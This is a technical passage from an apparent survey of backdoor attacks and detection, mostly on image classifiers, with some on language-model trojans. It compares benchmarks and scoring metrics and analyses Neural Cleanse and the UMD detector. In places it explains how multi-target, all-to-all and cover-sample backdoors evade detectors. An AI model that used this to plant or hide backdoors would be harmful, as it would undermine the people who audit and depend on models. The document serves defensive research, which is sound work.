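*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) implements 20 attacks and 32 defences. In the "model zoo" on its website, a tester can choose a dataset, network, attack and poisoning rate, then download the trained model with its poisoned training and test images. The main evaluation pairs 12 attacks with 16 defences on four datasets, four networks and five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%.

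Wu and colleagues classify their 20 attacks by who controls the training, by properties of the trigger and by whether poisoned images keep their correct labels, but not by label map, so the label maps take some work to establish. They define attack success as the share of poisoned images that the model assigns to "the target class", which suggests a single target. One of the attacks is TaCT, the recipe with cover samples, so its models should be source-specific. Adap-Blend, the blended attack by Qi and colleagues, also uses correctly labelled triggered images but is all-to-one.

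The tester can find the label map by comparing the label of each poisoned training image in the downloaded files with the image's original class. The tester can then stamp the trigger on test images from every class and fill in the matrix described in the previous section.

TrojanZoo is clearer. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *TrojanZoo*, provide 8 attacks and 14 defences, and write the attacker's goal as

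$$\min_{r,\,\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,\ell(f_\theta(x\oplus r),\,t)+\lambda\,\ell(f_\theta(x),\,y)\big]$$

where $x\oplus r$ is the image with trigger $r$ and $\lambda$ balances the two losses. The target $t$ is the same for every true class $y$, so the backdoor is all-to-one, and there is no third term for cover samples. This applies to TrojanZoo's version of BadNets too.

*BackdoorBox* (2023) is a Python toolbox of attacks and defences. Its users should check the label map in an attack's settings before they train a model. The label map should also be checked for models from other sources, such as the IEEE Trojan Removal Competition.

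### TrojAI

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme in 2019, and NIST ran the tests. The organisers call backdoors "trojans". In the final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) count 19,264 models, about half of which have backdoors. About 6,800 are image classifiers, and the rest are for object detection, text, malware detection and simulated agents. The newest models are from 2024.

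Most of the image classifiers recognise invented traffic signs pasted onto street scenes. The label maps vary by round:

- **June 2020.** The training set in NIST's *image-classification-jun2020* has 1,000 five-class models, half of them poisoned. NIST gives the size, shape and colour of the triggers but not the source classes. It also warns that four models marked as poisoned contain no trigger. A tester who kept them would count four correct "clean" verdicts as misses.
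- **August 2020.** NIST's *image-classification-aug2020* has 1,104 training models with 5 to 25 classes. The trigger affects one class, two classes or all of them, and has one target, so the maps are one-to-one, two-to-one and all-to-one.
- **September 2022.** NIST's *image-classification-sep2022* has 288 training models with up to about 130 classes and zero, one, two or four triggers each. Some triggers work only in a particular place, colour or texture.

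The August 2020 round is useful for comparing label maps because the number of source classes was one of three factors that NIST deliberately varied. NIST does not list correctly labelled triggered images among the factors in that round, and without such images in training, a trigger tends to work on other classes too. A tester should therefore measure the false-trigger rate before treating these models as source-specific. For polygon triggers, the download includes the trigger and 10 to 20 clean example images per class, which is enough for a rough measurement.

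In the September 2022 round, NIST made much more use of "spurious triggers", triggers added to a training image without changing its label. Reese and colleagues explain that TrojAI put triggers on non-source classes during training so that the network would learn the class pair and not just the patch. These triggered images are the same as cover samples. NIST also put spurious triggers into the training data of clean models. Those models are a good control because a detector that only responded to an odd polygon appearing many times in a network's training data would wrongly flag them.

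A TrojAI model with four triggers contains four one-to-one backdoors, each with its own source and target class, so it is not a several-to-several backdoor in the sense used here. A detector that looks for several class pairs with a shared trigger may correctly find none. TrojAI also has "one-to-two" models, in which one source class goes to either of two targets depending on the trigger. Reese and colleagues describe "global" triggers that move every class to one target, but no trigger that moves each class to a different label.

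In the detection rounds, contestants submitted a program that took a model and returned the probability that it contained a backdoor. NIST ran the programs on models the contestants had never seen. The task does not assume any particular label map.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

The first Trojan Detection Challenge was part of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2022. Its organisers, Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, report in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2023) that they trained 8,000 networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB. Every backdoor was all-to-one with a random target label.

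The rules of one track relied on each backdoor having a single target label. Contestants received networks that they knew to be backdoored and had to name the target of each, and the organisers scored them on accuracy. The winning team got 98.6% right, compared with 55.7% for Neural Cleanse. On a ten-class model with the cyclic map, all ten labels are targets, so any answer would be correct but would describe only a tenth of the backdoor. A one-to-one model does have a single target, but knowing that it is "speed-limit" is of limited use to someone who needs to know that stop signs are the ones at risk.

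In another track, contestants had to mark the area that the trigger covered, a task that suits any label map as long as the trigger is a patch. The team that won the target-label track also achieved the best overlap between the marked and true areas, but it was only 28.4%, so the team could evidently identify the target without locating the trigger precisely. Contestants had labelled training networks made by the same procedure as the test networks, so some winning methods may have relied on regularities that other backdoors lack.

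In another track, contestants took the attacker's role and trained 200 backdoored MNIST networks. The goal was to keep attack success above 97% while preventing three standard detectors from telling the networks from clean ones. Against the best entry, the detectors did no better than guessing. For the final round, Mazeika and colleagues used the second-placed team's method to make new networks, and two teams separated the backdoored ones from the clean ones perfectly. Failure by a few known detectors is therefore weak evidence that a backdoor is undetectable.

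The 2023 edition moved to language models. Contestants in *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023) received a model containing thousands of backdoors and had to find the triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) explains that contestants already had the harmful texts the triggers were meant to produce. Each trigger had its own target text, so there were no source classes and no label map. The organisers scored contestants on recall, or how well they recovered the planted triggers, and on how reliably the triggers they submitted produced the target texts. The best recall was about 0.16, close to a simple baseline that sampled sentences at random. Producing the target texts was much easier, because the model also produced them in response to triggers that nobody had planted.

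For readers who want to run their own attacks on language models, *BackdoorLLM* (2024) provides a standard pipeline, and *ELBA-Bench* (2025) focuses on attacks that change few or none of a model's weights. A label map makes sense for a language model only when it has to choose from a fixed list of answers.

### The label maps compared

| Collection | Run by | Size | Label maps | Triggered images with correct labels | What a contestant or tester produces | Score |
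|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorBench | Research group in Shenzhen | 20 attacks, 32 defences | Check each download; TaCT is source-specific | Yes, in TaCT and Adap-Blend | A new attack or defence | Clean accuracy, attack success, recovery of true labels |
| TrojanZoo | Research group led from Pennsylvania State University | 8 attacks, 14 defences | All-to-one only | Not in the general objective | A new attack or defence | 6 measures for attacks, 10 for defences |
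| TrojAI, August 2020 | IARPA and NIST | 1,392 models, including test sets | One-to-one, two-to-one, all-to-one | None listed | Probability of a backdoor | Cross-entropy, later AUC |
| TrojAI, September 2022 | IARPA and NIST | 720 models, including test sets | Class pairs with up to four separate triggers | Yes | Probability of a backdoor | Cross-entropy, later AUC |
| Trojan Detection Challenge 2022 | Academic researchers | 8,000 models | All-to-one only | None described | Suspicion score, target label, trigger area or evasive models, depending on the track | AUC, accuracy or overlap |
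| Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 | Center for AI Safety and academic researchers | Thousands of backdoors in one language model | None; each trigger has its own target text | Not applicable | Triggers | Recall and success at producing the target |

### Reading the scores

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose that 80% of the backdoored models in a test are all-to-one and 20% are all-to-all. A detector that always ranks the all-to-one models above the clean ones, and cannot distinguish the all-to-all models from clean ones at all, gets

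$$0.8\times 1+0.2\times 0.5=0.90$$

Reese and colleagues selected 96 submissions to TrojAI's September 2022 round that were good enough to analyse, and these submissions had an average AUC of 0.924. A detector can have a respectable overall AUC and still fail completely on one label map, so it is better to calculate the AUC separately for each map, always against the same clean models. Reese and colleagues broke down their results by other factors, and found that the selected detectors correctly judged 76% of models with fewer than 15 classes and 87% of those with more.

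AUC also leaves out the choice of a threshold, so a detector can score well without providing a usable one. Someone who has to accept or reject a single model needs a threshold and its false-alarm rate. TrojAI originally used cross-entropy, which penalised confident mistakes heavily. Teams therefore spent much of their time adjusting their probabilities, for example by never predicting exactly 0 or 1, and this was one reason the programme switched to AUC.

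A high score can also come from the way the organisers made the models. In one of TrojAI's language-model rounds, the organisers repeated trigger phrases so often during training that a model given the word "mercury" would continue with "laboratory thermometer", the rest of the trigger. Such a trigger is easy to find, but the same method may not work on a more careful attack. Reese and colleagues also found detection much easier when all the models were fine-tuned copies of one original, since a detector could then compare each copy with the original.

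Scores for removing backdoors have their own complications. TrojAI's fidelity score multiplies the proportional fall in attack success by the share of clean accuracy that remains:

$$\text{Fidelity}=\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

BackdoorBench has a defence effectiveness rate (DER) and a robust improvement rate (RIR):

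$$\text{DER}=\frac{\max(0,\text{fall in ASR})-\max(0,\text{fall in clean accuracy})+1}{2}$$

$$\text{RIR}=\frac{\max(0,\text{rise in R-Acc})-\max(0,\text{fall in clean accuracy})+1}{2}$$

where R-Acc is the share of triggered images that get their true label. Take the two defences from the previous section, which both cut attack success from 87% to 6%, but after which the model labels 85% and 30% of triggered images correctly. Assume that the figure was 5% before the defence and that clean accuracy does not change. Fidelity is 0.93 for both and DER is 0.905 for both. RIR is 0.90 for the first and 0.625 for the second, so it is the only one of the three that separates them.

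DER also works badly for a source-specific backdoor if the tester counts triggered images from every class. In the earlier example with 43 classes, the pooled success rate was 6.9%. A perfect defence could lower it by only 6.9 points, giving a DER of 0.53, while a defence that did nothing would get 0.50.

A defence may also look better than it is if it is tested only on heavily poisoned models. Wu and colleagues tested four defences that retrain a model on a small clean dataset. As the poisoning rate rose, attack success after these defences first increased and then fell sharply. In one attack, the backdoored model classified 99% of the clean retraining images correctly at a 5% poisoning rate but only 92% at 10%. They suggest that retraining changes the weights more at the higher rate because the model has more left to learn.

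### A minimum test set

No collection in the table is documented as having every label map needed for a thorough test. Combining collections is risky because a detector might tell one project's clean models from another's backdoored models by their training recipes. It is safest to train the whole set with one recipe and a different random seed for each model, and to use the ready-made models as an additional test.

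| Models | Number | Check before use | Reason for including them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, half of them trained on some triggered images with correct labels | 60 | Ordinary accuracy | They give the false-alarm rate, including false alarms caused by a pattern that the network has seen but that changes nothing |
| All-to-one | 20 | Attack success close to 100% | Most published results are for this map, so a failure here probably means that the tester has set up the detector wrongly |
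| One class pair, with cover samples | 20 | Success on the source class and false triggers in each other class | Only one class moves. Without cover samples the trigger would affect other classes, and a search for one target label might succeed for that reason |
| Several-to-several: three pairs with different targets and one shared trigger | 20 | Success for each pair | There are several targets, but most classes keep their labels, so a method can fail either by expecting one target or by expecting every class to move |
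| All-to-all, cyclic | 20 | Success for each class close to the model's accuracy on that class | Every label is a target, so no label stands out from the rest |

The numbers of models are a compromise between the work of testing more models and the certainty of the results. If a detector finds all 20 backdoored models of one kind, the 95% Wilson interval for its true detection rate extends down to about 84%. If it flags none of the 60 clean models, the interval for its false-alarm rate extends up to 6%. With fewer models, a tester would learn little from a perfect result.

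CIFAR-10 and GTSRB are good datasets to start with. A model's recognition accuracy limits how well an all-to-all backdoor can work, and Wu and colleagues' honestly trained ResNet-18 variant reached 93.7% on CIFAR-10 and 98.1% on GTSRB, but only 57.8% on Tiny-ImageNet. Small images also shorten training. Reese and colleagues put the training time for even a simple TrojAI image classifier at 5 to 10 hours on a data-centre GPU, which would be 700 to 1,400 hours for 140 models.

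BackdoorBench's code is a convenient starting point for the last two rows because it changes the labels of poisoned images in a separate function, where a tester can supply the label map. On CIFAR-10, a poisoning rate of 5% should be enough for a working all-to-all backdoor. Anyone testing a removal method should repeat the set at a lower rate at which the backdoor still works.

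## Searching a model for a single target label

Neural Cleanse (Wang et al., 2019) is the best-known method for finding a backdoor in a finished model. For each label, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model give that label to almost any image. This search is called trigger inversion. Neural Cleanse then checks whether one label's pattern is much smaller than the others. The method often fails on backdoors that are not all-to-one, for reasons that depend on the label map.

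### One search per label

As in the earlier formula for a sticker, a candidate trigger consists of a pattern, here written $\Delta$, and a mask $m$. The mask can now take any value between 0 and 1, so an optimiser can adjust it gradually. Let $A(x,m,\Delta)$ be the image $x$ with this trigger added. For each label $t$, the search solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\sum_{x\in X}\ell\big(t,\,f(A(x,m,\Delta))\big)+\lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

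where $X$ is the set of clean images, $f$ is the model and $\ell$ is a loss that is small when the model gives label $t$. The term $\|m\|_1$ is the sum of all mask values, so a solid sticker of 4 by 4 pixels counts as 16. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two aims. Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images get label $t$. They found that detection did not depend much on this exact threshold.

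The method relies on a chain of two inequalities. Let $|T_t|$ be the size of the attacker's trigger for label $t$, and $\delta_{\forall\to i}$ the size of the smallest pattern that sends every image to label $i$:

$$\delta_{\forall\to t}\;\le\;|T_t|\;\ll\;\min_{i\neq t}\,\delta_{\forall\to i}$$

For an all-to-one backdoor, the left-hand inequality follows from the definition. The attacker's trigger sends every image to $t$, so the smallest pattern that does so cannot be larger than the trigger. The right-hand inequality is an assumption that a pattern has to cover much more of the image to reach any other label.

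On models with a white square as the trigger, the search found patterns in the right place but smaller than the original, with a mask size of 12.0 instead of 16 on MNIST and 14.7 instead of 16 on GTSRB. The match was much looser on one face recogniser, where the attacker had designed the trigger to excite particular neurons. That trigger had a mask size of 3,481, but the search found a pattern of size 311 in a different part of the picture that still worked on more than 97.5% of images.

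### The anomaly index

The search leaves one mask size per label, $L_t=\|m_t\|_1$. To find out whether one of them is unusually small, Wang and colleagues take the median $\tilde L$ of all the sizes and measure their typical spread by the median absolute deviation:

$$\sigma=1.4826\cdot\operatorname{median}_t\,|L_t-\tilde L|,\qquad \text{index}_t=\frac{|L_t-\tilde L|}{\sigma}$$

The factor 1.4826 makes $\sigma$ equal to the standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The method uses medians because one extreme value hardly changes them. It flags a label if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

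The example output that Wang and colleagues publish with their code comes from a backdoored GTSRB model. The median is 64.5, the scaled deviation $\sigma$ is 13.2 and label 33 has a mask of size 16.1. Its index is therefore

$$\frac{64.47-16.12}{13.24}=3.65$$

With these figures, any label whose mask is smaller than about 38 would count as suspicious, and only label 33 does. In the paper, all six backdoored models had an index above 3, and all the matching clean models had an index below 2.

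The threshold of 2 can flag many clean models. If mask sizes were normally distributed, about 2.3% of ordinary labels would fall more than two deviations below the median. If the labels are also independent, a clean model has a 21% chance of at least one such label with 10 classes and a 63% chance with 43. At that 2.3% rate, about 29 labels would be falsely flagged in a recogniser of 1,283 faces, and Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged 23 in one of that size. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes any model with an index above 2 as more than 95% likely to have a backdoor. This confuses how rarely an ordinary label scores above 2 with how likely a flagged model is to have a backdoor.

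Xiang and colleagues raise the threshold with the number of values compared, so that the chance of any false flag stays at 5%. Their formula gives a threshold of about 2.6 for 10 labels, 3.0 for 43 and 3.94 for 1,283. The real target in the face recogniser had an index of 3.92, so the 3.94 threshold would have narrowly missed it. Yao, one of the inventors of Neural Cleanse, acknowledges in the thesis *Practical Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning Systems* (2020) that the threshold may need recalibrating for each new system.

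A large trigger can also escape detection, because its mask is no longer small compared with the masks for the other labels. On GTSRB, Wang and colleagues could no longer detect the backdoor once the white square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image.

### Many labels with a trigger each

The index looks for a label that differs from the majority, so it stops working when the majority has been tampered with. Here are invented mask sizes for three models with ten labels:

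| Model | Mask sizes for labels 0 to 9 | Median | Scaled deviation | Highest index among small masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One target label | 15, 58, 61, 68, 65, 62, 66, 60, 70, 64 | 63 | 4.4 | 10.8 |
| Five target labels, each with its own trigger | 15, 16, 14, 17, 15, 62, 66, 60, 70, 64 | 38.5 | 34.8 | 0.7 |
| No label with a small mask | 67, 58, 61, 68, 65, 62, 66, 60, 70, 64 | 64.5 | 4.4 | 1.5 |

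In the second row, five masks are visibly smaller than the others, at about a quarter of their size. But the median falls in the gap between the two groups, more than 21 away from every mask, so the scaled deviation rises to 34.8 and no label counts as an outlier. The index is lower than in the third row, where nothing is wrong.

In real models, detection fails before half of the labels have triggers. Wang and colleagues put triggers of different colours into one model, each with its own target label, and added more until detection failed. The method worked with triggers for up to about 8 of 43 labels on GTSRB, 3 of 10 on MNIST, and 24 of 65 and 375 of 1,283 on two face datasets. A rough calculation gives a similar limit. If ordinary masks are normally distributed with the median and deviation from the GTSRB output above, and each trigger has size 16, the index drops to 2 when about a quarter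 of the labels have triggers.

An attacker can go well past this limit. Most of the networks that Wang and colleagues tested could hold a separate trigger for every label without losing clean accuracy. The triggers became less reliable only in the network that recognises 1,283 faces, once more than about 16% of its labels had one.

*Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* reports a top index of 1.65 for a CIFAR-10 model with a different target for each colour channel, against 1.32 for a clean model. But the single-target version scored only 0.81, so the faint triggers may have affected the index more than the number of targets did.

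### One trigger that permutes the labels

With a single trigger and the cyclic map, the left-hand inequality fails. The search for label 4 needs a pattern that sends more than 99% of images to that label, but the attacker's trigger sends only images of class 3 there. The search therefore has to find another pattern, which will probably be about as large as in a clean model. The masks then look like those in the third row of the table.

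An all-to-all backdoor with few targets is only slightly easier to find by searching for a single target label. If seven classes go to "dog" and three to "truck", the trigger sends 70% of images to "dog", and the search must still add enough to the pattern to move the other 30% there too.

Wang and colleagues did not test this case, since each of their triggers had a single target. Xiang and colleagues tested it with 20 models for each label map. The table gives the share of models that Neural Cleanse flagged.

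| Dataset | Clean | All-to-one | Several-to-several | All-to-all, random permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 10% | 85% | 25% to 35% | 35% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 55% | 20% to 30% | 30% |

On GTSRB, the method found most all-to-one backdoors and missed about two thirds of the others. On CIFAR-10, it flagged clean models more often than all-to-all ones, so a flag there is not evidence of an all-to-all backdoor. Its detection rate for all-to-one backdoors was only 15 percentage points above its false-alarm rate. One reason may be that half of the backdoored models used a faint X-shaped pattern across the whole image as the trigger, and a search for a small mask is poorly suited to finding it.

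An earlier comparison gave even worse results. In *One-Pixel Signature*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2020) trained hundreds of clean and backdoored networks on four datasets, and Neural Cleanse classified between 54% and 63% of them correctly. For all-to-all backdoors, its accuracy was around 50%, which is what guessing gives if half the models are clean. The triggers varied in shape and position, even within one model, so the label map doesn't explain all of this weakness.

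### A trigger for one source class

A source-specific trigger also fails the 99% condition because it works on too few images. If it turns only stop signs into speed-limit signs, it works on about one image in 43, and the search for "speed-limit" has to find a pattern that works on all the others.

Tang and colleagues tested this with TaCT, the attack that uses cover samples. They trained 1,376 backdoored GTSRB models, using each of the 43 classes as the target and 32 combinations of trigger and position for each. They then ran the original Neural Cleanse code with its threshold of 2:

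| | Target label | Other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 89 | 3,096 |
| Not flagged | 1,287 | 54,696 |

The method flagged 89 of the 1,376 target labels (6.5%) and 5.4% of the non-target labels, so a target was hardly more likely to be flagged than any other label. Of the flags, 2.8% were correct, compared with 2.3% for labels picked at random. On average, the method gave a defender more than two false suspects per model, and it usually missed the real target.

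Cover samples account for much of the difference in detection. Yang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on their one-to-one CIFAR-10 models, with and without cover samples. They counted a trial as a success only if the method flagged the model and identified the correct target.

| Trigger | Without cover samples | With cover samples |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 94% | 48% |
| Faint chessboard | 70% | 42% |
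| Single pixel | 78% | 10% |
| Blended patch | 60% | 48% |

Without cover samples, the trigger already works on many images from other classes, and the optimiser can presumably strengthen it until it works on nearly all of them. A tester who built "source-specific" models with the basic recipe and the patch would therefore conclude that Neural Cleanse detects such backdoors well.

If the 99% condition were lowered enough for a source-specific trigger to pass, harmless patterns could pass too. With ten equal classes, a tenth of the images already have the target label before anyone adds a pattern, and a clean network may confuse similar classes. Wang and colleagues suggest searching separately for each class pair and report success on one MNIST model, but this requires many more searches.

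### Patching every label

Wang and colleagues found that when a model has many triggers, the outlier test fails but trigger inversion still works. For every tampered label in the GTSRB models, the search recovered a pattern that looked like the attacker's trigger and was smaller than the patterns for untouched labels. A cautious defender could inspect the patterns by eye, or remove whatever the search found for each label without first deciding whether the model has a backdoor.

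To remove the backdoor, the defender takes a clean sample a tenth the size of the training set, adds the recovered pattern to a fifth of the images and keeps their correct labels. One pass of extra training on this sample trains the model to ignore the pattern, much as cover samples do during an attack. On a GTSRB model with one target label, this lowered attack success from 97.4% to 0.14% and clean accuracy from 96.5% to 92.9%. The same training on clean images alone left attack success at 95.7%.

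When all 43 labels had their own trigger, patching every label in this way cut the average attack success rate to 2.83%. Patching untampered labels seems to do little harm. In the two models where the method wrongly flagged labels, removing those patterns as well reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Several triggers can also share one label, and a single search then finds only one of them. Wang and colleagues backdoored a GTSRB model with nine triggers, each a white square in a different position, all with the same target label. Three rounds of searching and patching brought the success rate of every trigger below 5%.

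This remedy works because each trigger sends all images to one label, so the search can find it. With a permutation or a source-specific trigger, the search for each label probably ends in some unrelated pattern, and training the model to ignore that pattern gives no assurance that it will ignore the real trigger. None of the patching experiments covers these cases. Patching every label may also make a company's classifier safer, but it doesn't show whether the supplier tampered with it.

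Patching every label also takes longer than detection, because the defender has to finish every search. To detect backdoors in models with many labels, Wang and colleagues save time by stopping every search early, then finishing only those for the 100 most suspicious labels and 100 random ones for comparison. On the face recogniser with 1,283 labels, this reduced the time from 5.2 hours to 1.3. Searches take longer on larger models. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* that Neural Cleanse needs more than eight days for a model with 250 classes.

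### Labels that are easy to reach without a trigger

Even with a single target label, the method can fail because the right-hand inequality is wrong. Some classes have such distinctive features that a small pattern is enough to make a clean model predict them. In a CIFAR-10 example from *Pick your Poison* (2023), the search recovered a pattern for "airplane" that looked like an actual airplane and worked almost perfectly, although nobody had poisoned that class.

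A naturally easy label can raise a false alarm in a clean model. In a backdoored model, its mask can be as small as the target's, so that the target no longer stands out. Yang and colleagues (2025) ran Neural Cleanse five times on each of ten clean models per dataset. It correctly identified the models as clean in 72% of trials on CIFAR-10, 62% on GTSRB and only 10% on a 40-class subset of Tiny-ImageNet. In the TrojAI final report, Reese and colleagues treat such natural weaknesses in clean models as a primary concern for detectors and propose testing whether they explain false alarms.

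Yang and colleagues try to correct for this by penalising patterns that resemble the label's own class. From ten clean images of class $t$, they first learn a mask $v_t$ that picks out the internal features by which the model recognises that class. They then add a penalty to the search for label $t$:

$$C_t(x')=\frac{1}{|D_t|}\sum_{x\in D_t}\max\Big(0,\;\cos\big(S(x'),\;v_t\odot S(x)\big)\Big)$$

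Here $x'$ is an image with the candidate pattern, $D_t$ is the set of clean images of class $t$, and $S$ gives the features at the network's last convolutional layer. The cosine is high when two sets of features point in the same direction, so a pattern that reaches "airplane" by drawing a small airplane gets a large penalty, while a white square that works only because of a backdoor gets little penalty.

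| Models | Neural Cleanse | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, CIFAR-10 | 72% | 70% |
| Clean, GTSRB | 62% | 74% |
| Clean, Tiny-ImageNet (40 classes) | 10% | 28% |
| One-to-one patch with cover samples, CIFAR-10 | 48% | 66% |
| One-to-one single pixel with cover samples, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 38% |

Each figure is the share of trials with the right verdict. The penalty helps in most rows, but the improved method still raises a false alarm in 72% of the trials with clean Tiny-ImageNet models. Like the original, it searches for a single outlier, so it offers no obvious help against a backdoor that permutes the labels.

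These results are worse than those in papers with more heavily poisoned models, partly because a low poisoning rate trains the trigger weakly and leaves less of a shortcut for the search to find.

According to *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026), most methods for inspecting trained classifiers compute a statistic for each class and look for a significant outlier. Some newer methods compute the statistic from the model's weights, which avoids the slow search.

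Before Neural Cleanse, Yao tried a similar search by looking for final-layer weights that training on clean images would change. In an MNIST model, most of these weights belonged to the target label. In a GTSRB model, they were spread across other labels because the trigger worked by lowering those labels' scores instead of raising the target's.

Yu and colleagues combine several measures of how unusual each label's final-layer weights are. On a benchmark of more than 5,000 backdoored models, both all-to-one and all-to-all, they report detecting 97.2% with a false-alarm rate of 0.95%. Existing methods that need images detected fewer than 45.4%. With so few misses, their method must have caught most of the all-to-all models, unless these made up only a few percent of the benchmark.

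It is less clear why the method of Yu and colleagues should detect all-to-all backdoors. They say the weights are unusual because the trigger shifts the representation in a direction that favours one target label. A fixed shift cannot permute the labels, so the all-to-all models must have left some other trace in the final layer. Even when the method flags such a model, it names only one target class.

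## Searching a model by pairs of classes

A separate search for each class pair, which the inventors of Neural Cleanse suggested but tried on only one MNIST model, can find backdoors whose triggers do not send every image to one label. To test the pair s to t, a defender takes clean images of class s only and looks for the smallest pattern that gives them the label t:

$$\min_{\delta}\; d(x,\delta(x))\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x\in D_s}\mathbb{1}\big[f(\delta(x))=t\big]\;\ge\;\pi$$

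Here $D_s$ is the set of clean images of class s, $d$ measures how much the pattern changes an image, and $\pi$ is the success rate the pattern must reach. If the attacker's trigger reaches that rate on the pair, the smallest pattern cannot be larger than the trigger, whatever the label map does to other classes.

Neural Cleanse requires a success rate of 99%, which is too strict for all-to-all backdoors because their success rate rarely exceeds the model's accuracy on clean images. Xiang and colleagues therefore set the required rate, $\pi$, to 90% in UMD, their detector for class pairs. UMD worked about equally well at every rate below 100% that they tried.

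### Natural backdoors

The drawback is the number of searches: 90 instead of 10 for ten classes, and 1,806 instead of 43 for 43 classes.

More searches also mean more false alarms. Making a model classify cats as dogs takes a smaller pattern than making it classify every class as dogs, so even a clean model has some pairs with very small patterns. Researchers call these patterns natural or intrinsic backdoors, although nobody planted them. Xiang and colleagues measured their effect on PT-RED, an earlier detector that searches every pair but assumes a single target class. PT-RED flagged three of ten clean models on CIFAR-10 and eight of ten on GTSRB, which has twenty times as many pairs.

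Popovic and colleagues found natural backdoors while testing their detector on MNIST models from the Trojan Detection Challenge, where triggers could be as large as 10 by 10 pixels on a 28 by 28 image. In clean models, the patterns they recovered clustered in the middle of the image, where the digit is, and mostly led to the label 8. A patch of that size can redraw the digit. In models with a real patch trigger, every wrong guess at the target label was also 8. Two of the other three datasets each had a different dominant class, class 75 in one and class 11 in the other.

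A small pattern for one pair of classes is weak evidence of a planted backdoor, because the backdoor may be natural. UMD therefore looks for several pairs whose patterns also work on each other, which is expected if the pairs share a trigger but not if their backdoors are natural.

### How UMD groups the pairs

UMD first searches for a pattern for each pair of classes. The defender then applies each recovered pattern to clean images of every other class and records the labels the model assigns. For two pairs $a=(s,t)$ and $a'=(s',t')$, the transferability $T_{aa'}$ is the share of images of class $s'$ that the model labels $t'$ when they carry the pattern found for $a$.

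Xiang and colleagues prove that, with a perfect attack and a perfect search, a pattern found for one backdoor pair transfers to another backdoor pair at least as well as to a pair outside the backdoor. The theorem compares only those two cases and does not cover transfer between clean pairs. Real searches return approximate triggers, so experiments are needed to tell whether the gap is wide enough to use.

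The next step looks for a group $A$ of pairs whose patterns work on each other and not on anything else. No two pairs in the group may have the same source class, since each class can have only one target. UMD scores a group by

$$H(A)=\min_{a\in A}\frac{\sum_{a'\in A\setminus a}(T_{aa'}+T_{a'a})}{2(|A|-1)}\;-\;\max_{a\notin A}\frac{\sum_{a'\in A}T_{a'a}}{|A|}$$

The first term is the average transferability between the group's worst-fitting member and the rest. The second is how well the group's patterns work, on average, on the class pair outside the group where they work best.

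Suppose a digit recogniser has a backdoor with three pairs, 3 to 4, 5 to 6 and 8 to 9. It also has a natural backdoor from 4 to 9, because handwritten 4s and 9s look alike. These invented values show the transferability of each pattern:

| Pattern found for | On 3 to 4 | On 5 to 6 | On 8 to 9 | On 4 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 | | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 5 to 6 | 0.90 | | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 8 to 9 | 0.80 | 0.90 | | 0.30 |
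| 4 to 9 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | |

This example assumes that transferability is zero for all other pairs. The group of the first two pairs scores 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, because its patterns also work on the pair 8 to 9, which it leaves out. Adding that pair raises the score to 0.85 − 0.20 = 0.65. Adding 4 to 9 as well lowers it to 0.15, because patterns transfer poorly between that pair and the others in both directions. The group of three pairs scores highest, so the search identifies it as the backdoor.

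Trying every possible group of class pairs would take too long, so UMD starts with the two pairs that transfer best and adds one pair at a time, choosing the one that gives the highest score. It keeps the best group found along the way. Xiang and colleagues repeat the search from five starting points to avoid getting stuck with a poor group.

Some group always comes out on top, even in a clean model, so the last step tests whether its patterns are unusually small. For each pair, UMD takes the reciprocal of the pattern's size, $1/z_a$, so that small patterns give large values. It then compares the median inside the group with the median outside:

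$$r=\frac{\operatorname{med}_{a\in A}(1/z_a)-\operatorname{med}_{a\notin A}(1/z_a)}{1.4826\,\sigma}$$

As in the anomaly index, $\sigma$ is the median absolute deviation, but UMD computes it only from pairs outside the group. A backdoor with many pairs therefore cannot inflate the measure of normal spread, as many triggers in one model do when they defeat Neural Cleanse.

Suppose the three backdoor patterns in the example have sizes 10, 12.5 and 20, so their median reciprocal is 0.08. If the median reciprocal outside the group is 0.02 and $\sigma$ = 0.005, then $r$ is about 8.1. The threshold depends on the number of pairs outside the group. It is about 3.2 for 87 pairs, so UMD flags the model, and it would be about 4.0 for a 43-class model. In a clean model, the best group might contain one natural backdoor of size 12.5 and two ordinary pairs of sizes 45 and 50. The median reciprocal would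 then be 0.022 and $r$ only 0.3. A single natural backdoor cannot raise an alarm because one extreme value has little effect on the median.

### What the grouping achieves

Xiang and colleagues tested UMD on 280 backdoored classifiers, including the CIFAR-10 and GTSRB models on which Neural Cleanse often failed. Some of the classifiers have the faint X-shaped trigger and others have a small patch. UMD therefore runs a separate search for each kind of trigger, using 10 and 20 clean images per class, and flags a model if either search flags it.

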